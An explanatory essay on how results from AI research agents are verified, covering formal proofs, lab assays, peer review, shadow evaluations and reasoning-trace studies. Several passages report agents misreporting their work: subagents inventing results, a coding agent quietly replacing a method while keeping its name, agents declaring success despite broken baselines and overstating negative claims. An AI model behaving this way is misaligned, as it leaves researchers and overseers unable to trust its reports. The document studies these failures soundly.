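AI models did more of the checking for Anthropic's proof. Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026) quotes the company's paper as saying that AI models wrote the Lean proof, other instances of the same models reviewed it, and models also compared it with the printed version. This does not weaken the formal proof, but whether it matches the printed one is a matter of judgement, and a model that misread the printed argument once may well misread it again.

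People mostly worked on making the argument understandable. 许 (2026) reports in a Chinese news article, *OpenAI用AI反驳了支撑计算机科学近30年的基础性假设*, that OpenAI asked the computer scientist Ryan Williams to lead an outside review. Williams recruited Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi, who had proposed the hypothesis. OpenAI neither paid them nor asked them to sign a confidentiality agreement. Impagliazzo called the first write-up completely unreadable, and the team prepared a clearer version before the release. Within days, Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali posted simpler proofs, and a month later Cook (2026) reported another in *An elementary refutation of ETH*. Anyone who works through one of these proofs can confirm the result without relying on Lean or on either company.

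People can still draw a wrong conclusion from a correct theorem. ETH concerns running time as *n* grows without limit. Using the parameters in OpenAI's paper, Szeider calculated that the algorithm behind the main theorem is an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses (the rules of the puzzle). No computer could store an input that large. Even with the Lean proof, an agent could still falsely claim in an abstract that 3-SAT had become faster to solve in practice.

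### Drugs, cells and patient data

Biology has no equivalent of the proof checker Lean. A laboratory test takes weeks, its results are noisy, and it usually supports a narrower claim than the one people care about.

Google's Co-Scientist, described in *Nature* in 2026, is a group of agents built on the company's Gemini models. When a scientist gives it a research goal, some agents propose hypotheses and others criticize and rank them. Clinical Laboratory International reports that researchers tested it on three biomedical problems. In one, the system looked for existing drugs that might treat acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer. Specialists reviewed its suggestions and chose which to test, and one of those tested, an experimental compound called KIRA6, reduced the survival of three lines of leukaemia cells.

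The test measured the compound's effect on cells, so the result didn't depend on the system's explanation of why the compound should work. But specialists chose which of the system's candidates to test, which makes it hard to judge how good its suggestions were overall. A fairer estimate would need tests of the candidates they rejected, or of candidates they had picked without the system. Also, many compounds that kill cancer cells in a dish never become useful treatments.

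Another of the problems was how a certain kind of mobile DNA spreads between species of bacteria. Researchers at Imperial College London had already found the answer but had not yet published it. The DNA uses the tails of different viruses, which let it enter different hosts. Co-Scientist ranked the same explanation first. Because the experiments were already finished, nobody could adjust them to fit the system's hypothesis. This is good evidence that Co-Scientist can produce a correct hypothesis from the literature, although the researchers had already worked out which question to ask and had published related findings.

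Robin, developed by the non-profit FutureHouse, analyses laboratory results and uses them to choose the next experiment. It combines two literature-search agents, Crow and Falcon, with a data-analysis agent called Finch. Asked to find a treatment for dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness, Robin proposed helping cells at the back of the eye clear away debris. People ran the assays on the drugs it suggested. One of them, which blocks an enzyme called ROCK, increased the clearing. In the next round Robin proposed ripasudil, a ROCK inhibitor that doctors already use for glaucoma, and this drug also increased the clearing.

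Here the agent helped check the result, because Finch analysed the measurements. This makes the assay less independent of Robin than the KIRA6 test was of Co-Scientist, but the weakness isn't serious because others can reanalyse the raw data. Robin's explanation of the effect has weaker support. Finch found that ABCA1, a gene involved in moving fats out of cells, was more active in treated cells, which suggested a possible mechanism. To show that the drug works through ABCA1, researchers would at least have to block the gene and see whether the effect disappears.

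The evidence for OpenScientist, which *Nature Medicine* published in November 2026, comes from patient data. Scientists supply the question and the data set, and the system analyses the data semi-autonomously. According to Scripps AI Enablement, it completed an analysis of Alzheimer's biomarkers in 40 minutes that had taken people several weeks. Researchers had specified this analysis in advance, so it tested the system's ability to carry out an analysis more than its ability to make discoveries. In a second study, OpenScientist generated hypotheses about how multiple myeloma, another blood cancer, progresses. The hypotheses held up in an external cohort of 162, and the system correctly rejected the patterns in a randomized control data set.

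The randomized data make this a better test than the external cohort alone, because an agent prone to false positives would have reported patterns in the randomized data too. Both checks rely on data rather than on OpenScientist's description of its reasoning. They support the claim that certain features of the disease are associated, but not that any of them causes another.

In the review *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, Zitnik (2026) accepts that several systems have produced findings that laboratories then confirmed, but calls the path from a result back to a revised hypothesis "still often anecdotal". Robin's second round shows that an agent's next proposal can follow sensibly from a result, but it is a single case. Researchers would need many such rounds, including some with disappointing results, to learn how reliably this happens.

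### Kosmos

Most reports of discoveries describe only the best findings. The developers of Kosmos, a system from the company Edison Scientific, also had scientists grade the individual statements in its reports (Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues, *Kosmos*, 2025). A user provides a data set and an open-ended objective, and Kosmos works for up to 12 hours, cycling through data analysis, literature search and hypothesis generation. In an average run, it executes 42,000 lines of code and reads 1,500 papers. Its agents share findings through a structured store that the developers call a world model. Each statement in the final report cites the code or paper it came from.

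Independent scientists judged 102 statements from three reports and found 79.4 per cent of them accurate. Accuracy depended strongly on the kind of statement:

| Kind of statement | Accurate | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Results of data analysis | 47 of 55 | 85.5% |
| Claims from the literature | 23 of 28 | 82.1% |
| Interpretation, combining several findings | 11 of 19 | 57.9% |

The overall figure is fairly high because more than half of the statements were about data analysis. The 57.9 per cent matters more to someone reading the report to learn what the results mean. It is imprecise, because even if the 19 statements were independent, a 95 per cent confidence interval would run from about 36 to 77 per cent. All the statements came from only three reports, so one bad report could have affected the figures a lot.

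The gap is still what one would expect, because some kinds of statement are easier to check than others. A reader can rerun the code behind a correlation and open the paper behind a literature claim. Citations help less with an interpretation, because each cited result may be correct without the results together supporting the conclusion. The scientists' grades don't rely on Kosmos's own account of its work, but they measure only whether its statements are accurate, not whether the citations show how Kosmos actually arrived at them.

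Mitchener and colleagues also present seven discoveries, in fields from materials science to neuroscience. Four were new. The other three matched findings in unpublished manuscripts or preprints that Kosmos did not access during its runs. This is the same kind of check as the one on Co-Scientist's bacterial hypothesis, except that a base model could have read an available preprint during training. Collaborators estimated that one run did work that would have taken them about six months. That estimate measures how useful they found the output, some of which may have been wrong.

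### One accepted paper

The AI Scientist, from the Japanese company Sakana AI, produces whole papers about machine learning. It generates an idea, writes and runs the code, and drafts the manuscript. In 2025, its developers picked three manuscripts from a larger set and submitted them to a workshop at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. The organizers had agreed to the experiment, and reviewers knew that some submissions might come from an AI but not which ones. One manuscript scored above the acceptance threshold, and the developers withdrew it as arranged beforehand. *Nature* published an account of the system in 2026.

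The workshop accepted 70 per cent of submissions. If three manuscripts each had a 70 per cent chance, about two would be accepted on average, and the probability of at least one acceptance would be 1 − 0.3³ ≈ 97 per cent. One acceptance out of three is therefore slightly worse than expected for ordinary submissions, though the difference means little with so few papers. Writing a paper that reviewers placed among ordinary human work was still an achievement for a program.

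Acceptance at such a rate cannot say much about whether a paper is sound. By Bayes' rule, the probability that an accepted paper is sound is

P(sound | accepted) = P(accepted | sound) P(sound) / P(accepted).

The first factor on the right is at most 1 and the denominator is 0.7, so acceptance can multiply the probability that a paper is sound by at most 1/0.7, or about 1.4. If half of the submissions were sound, at most 71 per cent of the accepted papers would be sound, even if the reviewers accepted every sound paper.

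A more selective venue could in principle provide stronger evidence, but its decisions involve a lot of chance. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reviews two experiments at NeurIPS, another leading machine-learning conference. In 2014 and 2021, the organizers sent some submissions to two separate committees, which disagreed about whether to accept roughly a quarter of them. Because NeurIPS accepts only about a quarter of its submissions, this means each committee would reject about half of the papers the other accepted. For example, if each committee accepts 25 papers out of 100 and they disagree on 25, then each rejects about 12 or 13 of the other's 25.

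Reviewers can notice a confused argument, a missing comparison or an idea that somebody else has already published. They usually don't rerun experiments, and Kirgis and colleagues point out that NeurIPS tells them to examine the core arguments without verifying every line. Peer review therefore depends more on the agent's honesty than proof checking or a laboratory assay does. The KIRA6 test measured how cells responded to the compound itself, whereas a reviewer judges the manuscript, which is the agent's own account of what it did. If that account left out nine failed experiments, the reviewer would have no way of knowing.

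The same limits apply to more impressive acceptances. Intology says that a paper produced by its agent, Zochi, was accepted at ACL 2025, a major conference on language technology. People helped prepare the manuscript, review it internally and answer the reviewers. Kirgis and colleagues also note that generating papers is cheap, so a developer could submit many and announce only those that were accepted.

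### Failed runs, human choices and the route to the result

A few figures on failure are available for mathematics. In October 2026, three weeks before the ETH refutation, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts that resolved 372 open problems. Fortnow (2026), in *Open No More*, mentions that the model solved fewer than 10 per cent of the problems it received, which implies that it received more than 3,700. Someone deciding whether to believe the next proof before anyone has checked it most needs to know how many of the failures were wrong proofs. A model that admits failure on nine problems out of ten is much easier to trust than one that submits a plausible but faulty proof for each of the nine. Melanie Matchett Wood, one of the mathematicians who checked the unit distance proof, observes that a success like this one doesn't show how often an AI claimed a proof and was wrong.

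In empirical research, failed attempts can change how strong the evidence for a result is, as in the earlier example of one positive finding from 20 tests. Edison Scientific says that Kosmos often pursues findings that are statistically significant but scientifically irrelevant, and that its staff often run the system several times on the same objective. Repeated runs are sensible, but a reader who sees only the best report cannot tell whether its main finding appeared in every run or in one out of five.

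People also steer agents in ways that finished papers rarely show. In July 2026 Anthropic described how Claude had found mathematical weaknesses in cryptographic algorithms, as opposed to mistakes in the code that implements them. Anthropic also released the prompts, and Willison (2026) quotes several. The operator complained that models tend to assume such problems are impossible and so don't try, told Claude to aim at a harder target, and refused to let it change the targets. The operator supplied no mathematics in these messages but decided when Claude should keep going, and knowing when to give up on an approach is a large part of research.

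The same thing happened on a larger scale when an Anthropic employee who is not a mathematician asked Claude to attempt the Riemann hypothesis, which was then unproved. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) reports that Claude tried 650 ideas, none of which worked, and that the employee then told it to try again. Over the next day and a half, Claude coordinated about 60 subagents, which ran 2,400 shell commands and wrote hundreds of Python scripts. It did not prove the hypothesis, but it improved a longstanding lower bound on the fraction of the zeta function's zeros that satisfy it.

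It can be harder to establish where an idea came from than whether it is right. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a Lean-certified proof that solutions of the Navier-Stokes equations can break down. Scientific American reports that the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster accused the company of taking up the problem after learning about the method he and a colleague were using, which OpenAI denied. Quanta Magazine reports that both teams relied heavily on earlier work by Diego Córdoba. Lean can't settle such a dispute. Wood raises a related concern about the unit distance proof, which did not properly cite closely related ideas in the literature. When human authors leave out such a citation, readers assume they didn't know the work, but the work may well have been in a language model's training data.

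Whether a result counts as a discovery sometimes depends on how it was reached. In October 2025 an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems. Live in the Future recounts that Bloom, who runs the website that lists these problems, soon pointed out that the model had found solutions already in the literature. The mathematics was correct, and finding forgotten papers is useful, but nobody had discovered anything new. Exposing the mistake required searching the literature or looking at what the model had done, since checking the proofs more carefully would not have revealed it.

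For the zeta function result, Anthropic published a separate appendix in which Claude explains how it reached the bound. Mathematicians can check the bound from the proof without reading the appendix. To check the appendix, they would have to compare it with the logs of two sessions in which Claude wrote 31 million tokens (the word fragments that language models process), and the logs record only what Claude wrote and ran.

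## Open-ended projects graded by experts

Announcements of discoveries include little about the hypotheses an agent abandoned. Someone who knows the question has to follow a whole project to see how the agent treats those hypotheses. Kirgis and colleagues do this with what they call a shadow evaluation. They give an agent the central question of a paper that is not yet public, then ask the paper's authors to review the result as they would a conference submission. The agent can't look up the answer, and the reviewers have already spent months on the same question.

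### Two questions, six days each

They used two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026. One was about whether people can measure and control a language model's personality traits by changing its parameters. The other was about TabPFN and similar models, which make predictions from tables of medical, financial or other records. These models become less accurate, without warning, when new records differ from the examples they work from. Without knowing the correct answers for the new records, the agent had to design an alarm that detects a real fall in accuracy and ignores harmless changes. It was also supposed to use something specific to these models, such as their internal activations.

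Both agents ran Claude Opus 4.8 in the open-source scaffold OpenClaw. Each had six days, $3,000 of credit for model calls, additional credit for graphics processors (GPUs), and access to the web. A subagent that saw only the finished PDF reviewed each draft, and the agents could also send drafts to three outside AI review tools. People intervened three times to fix a fault in the scaffold, extend the original five-day deadline by a day, and ask for more readable rewrites.

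The agents handled the engineering well. They debugged rented GPUs, ran hundreds of experiments and supplied code to reproduce every result. Nine of the eleven colleagues who answered a question about this beforehand had expected an agent to get stuck in errors it couldn't resolve. The research was much weaker. David Africa, who co-wrote the personality paper, gave the agent's version a score of 2 out of 6, a reject. Viet Nguyen, who co-wrote the TabPFN paper, gave the agent's version of that paper 1 out of 6, a strong reject.

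### Hypotheses dropped after weak tests

Both reviewers thought the agents' opening hypotheses were reasonable and close to their own early ideas. But both agents dropped their most ambitious targets within the first ten hours. The personality agent had planned to spend about 42 hours exploring three methods. It stopped exploring after five hours, having got some positive results from the first method and ignored the other two. It had also aimed to show that training a trait would affect behaviour outside the training data, but it dropped this goal when an early test found no effect.

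The TabPFN agent considered six approaches and rejected all of them within fourteen hours. It had more than 100 hours left but never tried another approach to the original problem. Instead it wrote a paper arguing that a detector of the kind requested could not exist. Nguyen called the step from a few unsuccessful signals to the claim that no signal works "a huge leap". He added that, in his experience, the signals the agent tried do fail. The agent was probably right about each signal, but it had not justified the general conclusion.

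How far a negative result should lower a probability depends on how likely the test was to detect a real effect. Suppose that each of six ideas has a 0.3 probability of working, independently of the others. Suppose also that a small test detects a working idea only 40 per cent of the time and gives a false positive 5 per cent of the time. A negative result then has a likelihood ratio of 0.60 / 0.95, or about 0.63, and lowers the probability of that idea from 0.30 to about 0.21. After six negative results,

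P(at least one idea works) ≈ 1 − (1 − 0.213)⁶ ≈ 0.76.

The figure was 0.88 before any tests, so six failures have changed it surprisingly little. If the tests had detected working ideas 90 per cent of the time, the same six failures would have lowered it to about 0.23. These numbers are only illustrative, but the agents did use small data sets that were synthetic or hand-picked. Even strong tests of six ideas would not have ruled out the ideas the agent never tried.

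Synthetic data can also make a method look too good. As an alternative, the TabPFN agent proposed a detector that used only the model's predictions. Its AUROC was 0.76 on synthetic changes but 0.60 on real ones. AUROC is the probability that the detector gives a higher alarm score to a randomly chosen harmful change than to a randomly chosen harmless one, so guessing would score 0.5.

Both agents finished with more than half of their model credit unspent, so they had the budget for better tests. A researcher who is short of time may sensibly set an idea aside after one quick test, but reporting that the idea is false requires much stronger evidence.

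### Criticism answered with caveats

The agents' reviewing subagent raised many of the same criticisms as the human experts and never accepted a draft. In its last review of the TabPFN paper, it objected that a negative result for six hand-designed statistics "does not establish no advantage", which is essentially Nguyen's objection.

The agents mostly responded by narrowing their claims and adding qualifications, which can be the right approach. The TabPFN agent's experiments could have supported the narrow claim that six particular signals did not help on the data it used. But according to Nguyen, the introduction to its paper still presented the general negative claim as a major contribution. The agents also gave too much weight to the most lenient outside review tool, which had recommended accepting early drafts, and cited its verdict in their final reports.

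Single experiments could change what the agents claimed, even when the result was unwelcome. After its first review, the personality agent ran several stronger experiments that the reviewer had asked for. It later compared its method with a rival one, giving both the same training budget, and accepted the result, which overturned the paper's headline claim. With the extra day, it tested a new method for nine hours, found that the method failed, and recorded the failure. Even so, bad reviews never led either agent to start again with a different approach. The agents could have given the problem to a subagent that knew nothing about the failed attempts, but they rarely used subagents this way.

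Kirgis and colleagues disagree about the cause. Some blame a lack of creativity, others poor judgement or a tendency to get stuck on early conclusions. The logs fit all three explanations.

Dishonesty does not seem to be the problem. The team read the model calls and the code and found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments to make their results look better. Subagents invented or misreported results five times, but the main agent, which had instructions to check their work, caught every case. Nguyen praised the TabPFN paper for stating its limitations so fully, but he couldn't work out which detector had produced one of its tables, because the main text and an appendix described different procedures.

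### How much two rejections show

To check whether the scaffold was to blame, the team repeated the TabPFN project with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own scaffold, Codex. The agent spent its $3,000 in just over two days, mostly trying different hypotheses, and had little left when it began testing a candidate at larger scale. It improved on the earlier run by finding and using a real data set in which the records had changed. But its experiments were again too small, it contributed nothing new, and it also ended with a negative result. The two agents managed their budgets in opposite ways, so a shortage of credit can't explain both failures.

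The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had their own answers to the questions. Africa wrote that the agent's paper "basically misses the point of our paper", though he said he would leave that comment out of a formal review. The comment sounds like a preference for his own approach, but his main objections don't depend on it. They were that the agent picked the personality traits by hand, and that it measured each trait by counting words from a fixed list after training the model on text typical of that trait. The reviewing subagent, which had no rival paper to defend, raised both problems. But it rejected every draft, so nobody knows whether it would have recognized a good one.

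The design may also have encouraged negative papers, because the agents had to submit something and could not just report that they had failed. The scaffold fault reset the TabPFN agent's session 14 times and the personality agent's five times, and each reset lost some of the accumulated context. Kirgis and colleagues doubt that the resets mattered, since both agents failed in similar ways, but two runs are weak evidence. No human researcher attempted either question in six days for comparison, and the original researchers had months and far more GPU time.

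So there is good evidence that these papers were bad, but much less evidence about how often agents fail like this or why. The team plans further projects with GPT-5.6 Sol and with Anthropic's newer Opus 5 and Fable 5. The Fable 5 results may be hard to interpret because Anthropic deliberately limited that model's abilities in frontier AI research.

### When the method changes along the way

Trehan and Chopra (2026), in *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, describe four attempts, all with older models, to turn a machine-learning idea into a paper. Agents running Gemini 2.5 Pro proposed, planned and evaluated the work, and Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, carried it out. Three of the four attempts failed.

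One of these projects was meant to combine a model that predicts uncertain outcomes with a planner that searches through a tree of possible actions. Training was so slow that it completed less than 1 per cent of its steps in an hour. The coding agent replaced the tree search with a simpler, standard method and said this preserved the project's core idea. It kept the original name, which an evaluating agent later called a misnomer. If the evaluating agent had missed the change, a paper could have reported a test of a method that nobody had run. The experiment could not have tested either version anyway, because the game was so easy that the new method and the baseline both avoided disaster almost every time.

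Another attempt compared a new training method with a baseline that performed 95 per cent below its published level, partly because the code passed zeros to the program in place of real rewards. Trehan and Chopra found that agents often declared success despite failures like this, partly because the evaluating agent relied on optimistic summaries written during the experiment instead of the raw logs.

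These projects give little evidence about whether an agent would have abandoned a hopeless approach on its own, because people usually stopped failed experiments before the agent responsible for revisions could decide what to do.

The successful attempt did involve a large revision. The original idea was to detect jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, by giving the model the same prompt several times and flagging it if the answers varied a lot in meaning. This worked badly, and the revision agent proposed studying why. The resulting paper reports that the detector missed 85 to 98 per cent of harmful prompts. It attributes this to well-trained models refusing in nearly identical words, which leads the detector to classify the prompts as safe. Agents4Science 2025, an experimental conference that required AI first authors, accepted 48 of 254 valid submissions,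 including this paper.

This looks like what the TabPFN agent did, but the conclusion is better supported. The paper limits its claim to one version of the detector, compares it with simpler methods on two benchmarks and two families of models, and tests an explanation for the failure. Its abstract also states the original hypothesis, so readers can see that the evidence went against it. One weakness is that the revised plan began with the prediction that the detector would do worse than simple baselines on JailbreakBench, where it had just failed. That failure had helped prompt the hypothesis, so it could not also test it independently, and the second benchmark was a fairer test.

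The paper's candour is partly due to human intervention. The first automated drafts played down serious limitations, and a person had to point out that some outputs were degenerate and some results statistically insignificant. The study covers four projects, with one run of each and no systematic measurements, so it can show ways in which agents fail but not how common those failures are.

### Making agents persist

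If agents give up on ideas too early, developers could forbid them from doing so. *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (Du and Chung, 2026) tries this in Station, a simulated research community. Six agents, using models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, choose their own directions, run experiments and publish papers for one another over 300 rounds. Each agent must commit to a research proposal for at least 60 rounds. A supervising agent is instructed to refuse almost any earlier change of direction, even after negative results, unless the work has become impossible. Every 50 rounds, the agents must also criticize their own work as an outside expert would.

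Du and Chung took the research questions from three published papers, withheld the findings and turned off web access. They divided each paper's main findings into 10 to 12 claims and counted how many of these the final reports stated with supporting evidence. Two other systems got the same questions and at least as much time for experiments.

| Question | Station | Codex with several agents | AI Scientist-v2, three base models |
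|---|---|---|---|
| Does a game-playing program form plans? | 75.8% | 6.1% | 6.1–19.2% |
| Do language-model outputs have a simple underlying structure? | 70.4% | 33.3% | 32.4–37.0% |
| How do recurrent networks store information over time? | 41.9% | 6.7% | 0.0–11.1% |
| Average | 62.7% | 15.4% | 14.4–20.6% |

Without the supervisor and the periodic self-criticism, Station's score on the first question fell from 75.8 to 57.9 per cent. Together, the two measures account for about 18 of the 57 percentage points by which Station beat its best competitor on that question. Most of the advantage must come from something else, perhaps the mix of models, and Du and Chung acknowledge that they cannot separate the causes. Because they removed both measures at once, the result doesn't show how much the rule against changing direction helped by itself.

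The rule could help when agents drop a hypothesis after one weak test, but it could make things worse when an agent is right to give up. It also makes the agents' behaviour harder to interpret. When a researcher keeps working on an idea, that is usually some sign that they still think it is promising, but an agent in Station may continue only because the supervisor refused its request to stop. Continuing is acceptable as long as the agent records that its confidence has fallen, since people can reasonably pursue ideas they think are unlikely to work.

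Readers of Station's final reports might not learn about such a change. A separate agent writes each report from the stored records. Its instructions allow it to omit negative results unimportant to the main story and require it to present the strongest findings "confidently without unnecessary hedging". Du and Chung have published the full dialogues, so an outsider can reconstruct the search, but the report alone may not show how many ideas failed. The scoring doesn't make up for this, because it counts the target findings in a report and doesn't penalize false claims about anything else.

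The scores have other weaknesses. Du and Chung cannot rule out that some of the target findings were in the base models' training data, since the models' training cutoffs range from January 2025 to January 2026 and the earliest of the target papers came out in April 2025. Chung also co-authored that paper, though he and Du fixed the list of claims before running Station. GPT-5.5 graded the reports, and one of the paper's authors, who did not know which system had written each report, agreed with it on 64 of 66 judgements.

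One author also rated 24 of the agents' proposals that did not overlap with the paper's findings. Three-quarters got 1 or 2 points out of 5, mainly because they focused on details that would reveal little about the main question. Making an agent persist with such a proposal would only waste more time.

Two further projects had no target paper, and later tests checked the agents' findings. The first project studied models that misread images. The agents found that halving the output of certain components in one model's last two layers raised its score from 28 to 35 correct answers out of 40. When Du and Chung tried this on 1,000 new examples, the model improved only from 88.4 to 89.2 per cent. Three other models gained between 1.2 and 12.7 percentage points, so the effect seems to be real, but for the model the agents had studied it was much smaller than the original test suggested.

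The other project concerned subliminal learning, in which one model passes a trait, such as a liking for cats, to another through unrelated training data. The second model learns through a small set of added parameters, and the agents found that the trait transferred best when this set was of intermediate size. Human researchers independently reported the same pattern. Lawrence Feng then found that the pattern depends on how the model is trained, and that it disappears when the learning rate is adjusted to the size of the set and there is enough training data.

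## What reasoning traces show

Following a whole project closely is slow, so the studies that do it cover only a handful of projects, too few to show how often agents set evidence aside. Ríos-García and colleagues instead gave agents short problems with known answers, collected more than 25,000 runs, and analysed the reasoning step by step in just over 600 of them. By their count, agents left evidence unused in 68 per cent of these traces and revised a refuted belief in only 26 per cent, though both figures mean something narrower than they seem to.

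The problems come from eight domains. In four, the agent carries out a workflow: simulating molecules, building models of catalyst surfaces, training a program to predict a property of materials, or operating an atomic force microscope. In another, it plans how to synthesize a molecule by searching many possible routes within a budget. In the remaining three, it must infer a compound's structure, the layout of a resistor network or the ions in a solution. Five of the domains have several levels of difficulty. The easiest ion task has three to five candidate ions, and the hardest has 15 or more.

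Ríos-García and colleagues ran three base models, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the open-weight GPT-OSS-120B, in both the ReAct scaffold and the one without prompted thoughts, which they call tool calling. Their software, Corral, runs the agent and its environment as separate programs that exchange requests. Every agent therefore gets the same tools and the same responses, and any difference in results comes from the base model, the scaffold or chance. The models differed a lot. Claude in ReAct built every catalyst surface correctly and solved 28 per cent of the hardest ion tasks, while GPT-4o solved no circuits in either scaffold.

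### From a trace to a graph

An AI judge, again Claude Sonnet 4.5, labelled the traces in two passes. In the first, it read overlapping windows of 20 messages and labelled each message by its role. A *hypothesis* is a guess the agent could still revise. A *test* is any action that seeks information, and *evidence* is whatever a tool returns. A *judgement* interprets evidence, and a *commitment* is an answer the agent has settled on without full support and will not reconsider.

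In the second pass, the judge drew arrows between these steps. An arrow can run from a hypothesis to its test, from a test to the evidence it produced, or from evidence to a judgement or hypothesis it informs or contradicts. Ríos-García and colleagues also list *update* as an operation, but in the judge's instructions it is an arrow from an old hypothesis to the one that replaces it. The steps and arrows form an epistemic graph, which shows how the agent's claims depend on its evidence.

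A short, invented run of the ion task illustrates the method. The agent has a colourless solution that contains silver, lead or barium ions.

| Step | What happens | Label | Arrow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent adds hydrochloric acid | Test | produces 2 |
| 2 | A white solid forms | Evidence | informs 3 |
| 3 | The agent writes that barium would stay dissolved, so the ion is probably silver | Hypothesis | leads to test 4 |
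| 4 | It adds ammonia to the solid | Test | produces 5 |
| 5 | The solid does not dissolve | Evidence | informs 6 |
| 6 | It writes that silver chloride would have dissolved | Judgement | contradicts 3 |
| 7 | It writes that the ion must be lead | Hypothesis | replaces 3, leads to test 8 |
| 8 | It adds potassium chromate to a fresh sample | Test | produces 9 |
| 9 | A yellow solid forms | Evidence | informs 10 |
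| 10 | It writes that lead chromate is yellow and silver chromate is red-brown | Judgement | informs 7 |
| 11 | It submits lead | Final answer | |

A program then searches the graph for patterns. Steps 3 to 7 are a case of revision after refutation. If the agent had gone from step 5 straight to step 8 without comment, no arrow would leave step 5, and the trace would show evidence non-uptake. If the agent had written step 6 and then submitted silver, as it did with the ester, the trace would show an unresolved contradiction. A hypothesis with no arrow to a test is an untested claim. Even this careful run lacks one good pattern, several independent tests of one hypothesis, because the agent tested for lead only once. It could have heated the white solid as a second test, since lead chloride dissolves in hot water.

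Suppose instead that the agent had guessed lead at step 3. The ammonia result would have fitted the guess, so the agent would have had nothing to revise. Its graph would contain no update, which Ríos-García and colleagues count as a breakdown of reasoning.

### How common the patterns were

| Share of traces with the pattern | All | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-4o | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
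| Evidence non-uptake | 68% | 81% | 77% | 35% |
| Untested claim | 53% | 48% | 44% | 72% |
| No belief update | 71% | 57% | 78% | 82% |
| Revision after refutation | 26% | 41% | 21% | 13% |
| Unresolved contradiction | not given | 23% | 24% | 8% |
| Several independent tests of one hypothesis | 7% | 13% | 2% | 6% |

The figures for single models are averages across environments, taken from a table in the appendix. The text beside that table gives quite different figures, including revision rates of 4 per cent for Claude and 1 per cent for GPT-4o. The table is probably right, since its three revision rates average 25 per cent, close to the overall figure.

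Evidence non-uptake appeared in 82 per cent of traces from the workflow domains, 66 per cent from synthesis planning and 60 per cent from the domains where the agent had to infer hidden information. Untested claims appeared in 63 per cent of traces from these inference domains, a higher share than across all domains. No more than 10 per cent of traces in any group contained several independent tests of one hypothesis. Ríos-García and colleagues take this to mean that agents reason the same way whatever the problem, even though identifying ions requires repeatedly forming and testing hypotheses and running a simulation mostly does not.

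Each of these rates is the share of traces in which the pattern occurs at least once, so a single unused result is enough to put a trace among the 68 per cent. The runs were long, with an average of 15 to 39 messages from the agent, depending on the domain. Suppose an agent gets 22 results and uses each of them with a probability of 95 per cent, independently of the others. Then

P(at least one unused) = 1 − 0.95²² ≈ 0.68.

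An agent that ignores one result in twenty could therefore produce the headline rate per trace. The true share of unused results may be higher or lower, but a rate per trace is not enough to calculate it.

Some unused results also need no comment from the agent. The judge had to label every tool output as evidence, including messages confirming that a file was saved. This may be why the workflow domains, where such messages are frequent, have the highest rate of non-uptake. It may also explain why Claude, which had the best scores and made the most tool calls, left evidence unused in far more traces than GPT-OSS-120B, which had some of the worst scores. If non-uptake as measured here were a good sign of poor reasoning, we would expect Claude to leave evidence unused in fewer traces than GPT-OSS-120B.

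### Who met contrary evidence?

Science News, in *AI bots ignore evidence. Can we trust them with science?*, reports that agents successfully used contradictory evidence to change their output "only 26 percent of the time". This revision rate is a share of all labelled traces, including those in which the agent's first idea was right and nothing contradicted it, so it does not mean that agents ignored contradictory evidence in the other 74 per cent.

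A fairer rate would count only the traces that contained contrary evidence. Ríos-García and colleagues do not report one, but their table allows a rough estimate. Of Claude's traces, 41 per cent contained a revision after refutation and 23 per cent contained an unresolved contradiction. If no trace contained both, Claude revised its hypothesis in 41 of every 64 traces with a recorded contradiction, or 64 per cent. The same calculation gives 47 per cent for GPT-4o and 62 per cent for GPT-OSS-120B. If some traces contained both, these figures would be higher.

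These estimates leave out the worst cases, however. The judge had instructions to draw arrows only where explicit text supported them and to use no outside knowledge. When an agent did not comment on a contrary result, the judge would often have had no grounds for recording a contradiction. So the estimates mostly cover contradictions that the agents noticed, and the agents probably did worse on the rest. The 26 per cent figure is not an estimate of the true rate, which cannot be worked out from the published tables.

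The same applies to the 71 per cent of traces without any update. The table does show differences between models. Claude revised after refutation about twice as often as GPT-4o and three times as often as GPT-OSS-120B, and it was the most likely to test a hypothesis in several ways. Ríos-García and colleagues describe the structure of reasoning as similar across models, a claim that seems too strong given these differences.

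### How far to trust the labels

Three experts checked the judge's work on 25 traces and agreed with 95.7 per cent of its labels. They agreed with one another 92.6 per cent of the time, but their Cohen's kappa was only 0.067, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Ríos-García and colleagues explain that kappa is misleadingly low when nearly every label is correct, and they prefer an adjusted version called PABAK, which was 0.853.

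Their explanation is correct but incomplete. With two possible verdicts, PABAK is twice the raw agreement minus one, so it adds no information to the 92.6 per cent. The low kappa does add some, because it shows that the experts, who approved almost every label, seldom rejected the same ones.

The check also seems to have covered only labels that the judge had produced. If so, it reveals little about arrows the judge should have drawn but didn't, which matters because evidence non-uptake consists of a missing arrow. The judge was likely to leave out some arrows because it was told to omit any it was unsure of. It also saw only 20 messages at a time, so it could easily miss a link between a result and a much later conclusion. Both would push the non-uptake rate up.

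The labels also depend on what the agent wrote down. In the invented run, an agent might skip step 6 and go directly to the chromate test because the ammonia result had ruled out silver, but not write down that reason. An agent may also mention a result that played no part in its decision. Only experiments can settle whether written reasoning reflects what produced an answer.

Another part of the study better supports a more modest claim, that agents keep going in one direction for too long. Domain experts read 773 traces from Claude and GPT-4o, in both scaffolds, and marked notable steps. They found 1,465 steps in which an agent repeated tool calls without taking in new information, and only 176 in which it recognized a dead end and changed its approach. They also marked 1,433 attempts to validate a result, so the agents did check their work often. Only one expert read each trace, so the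 reliability of these marks is unknown, but they do not depend on an AI judge or on missing arrows.

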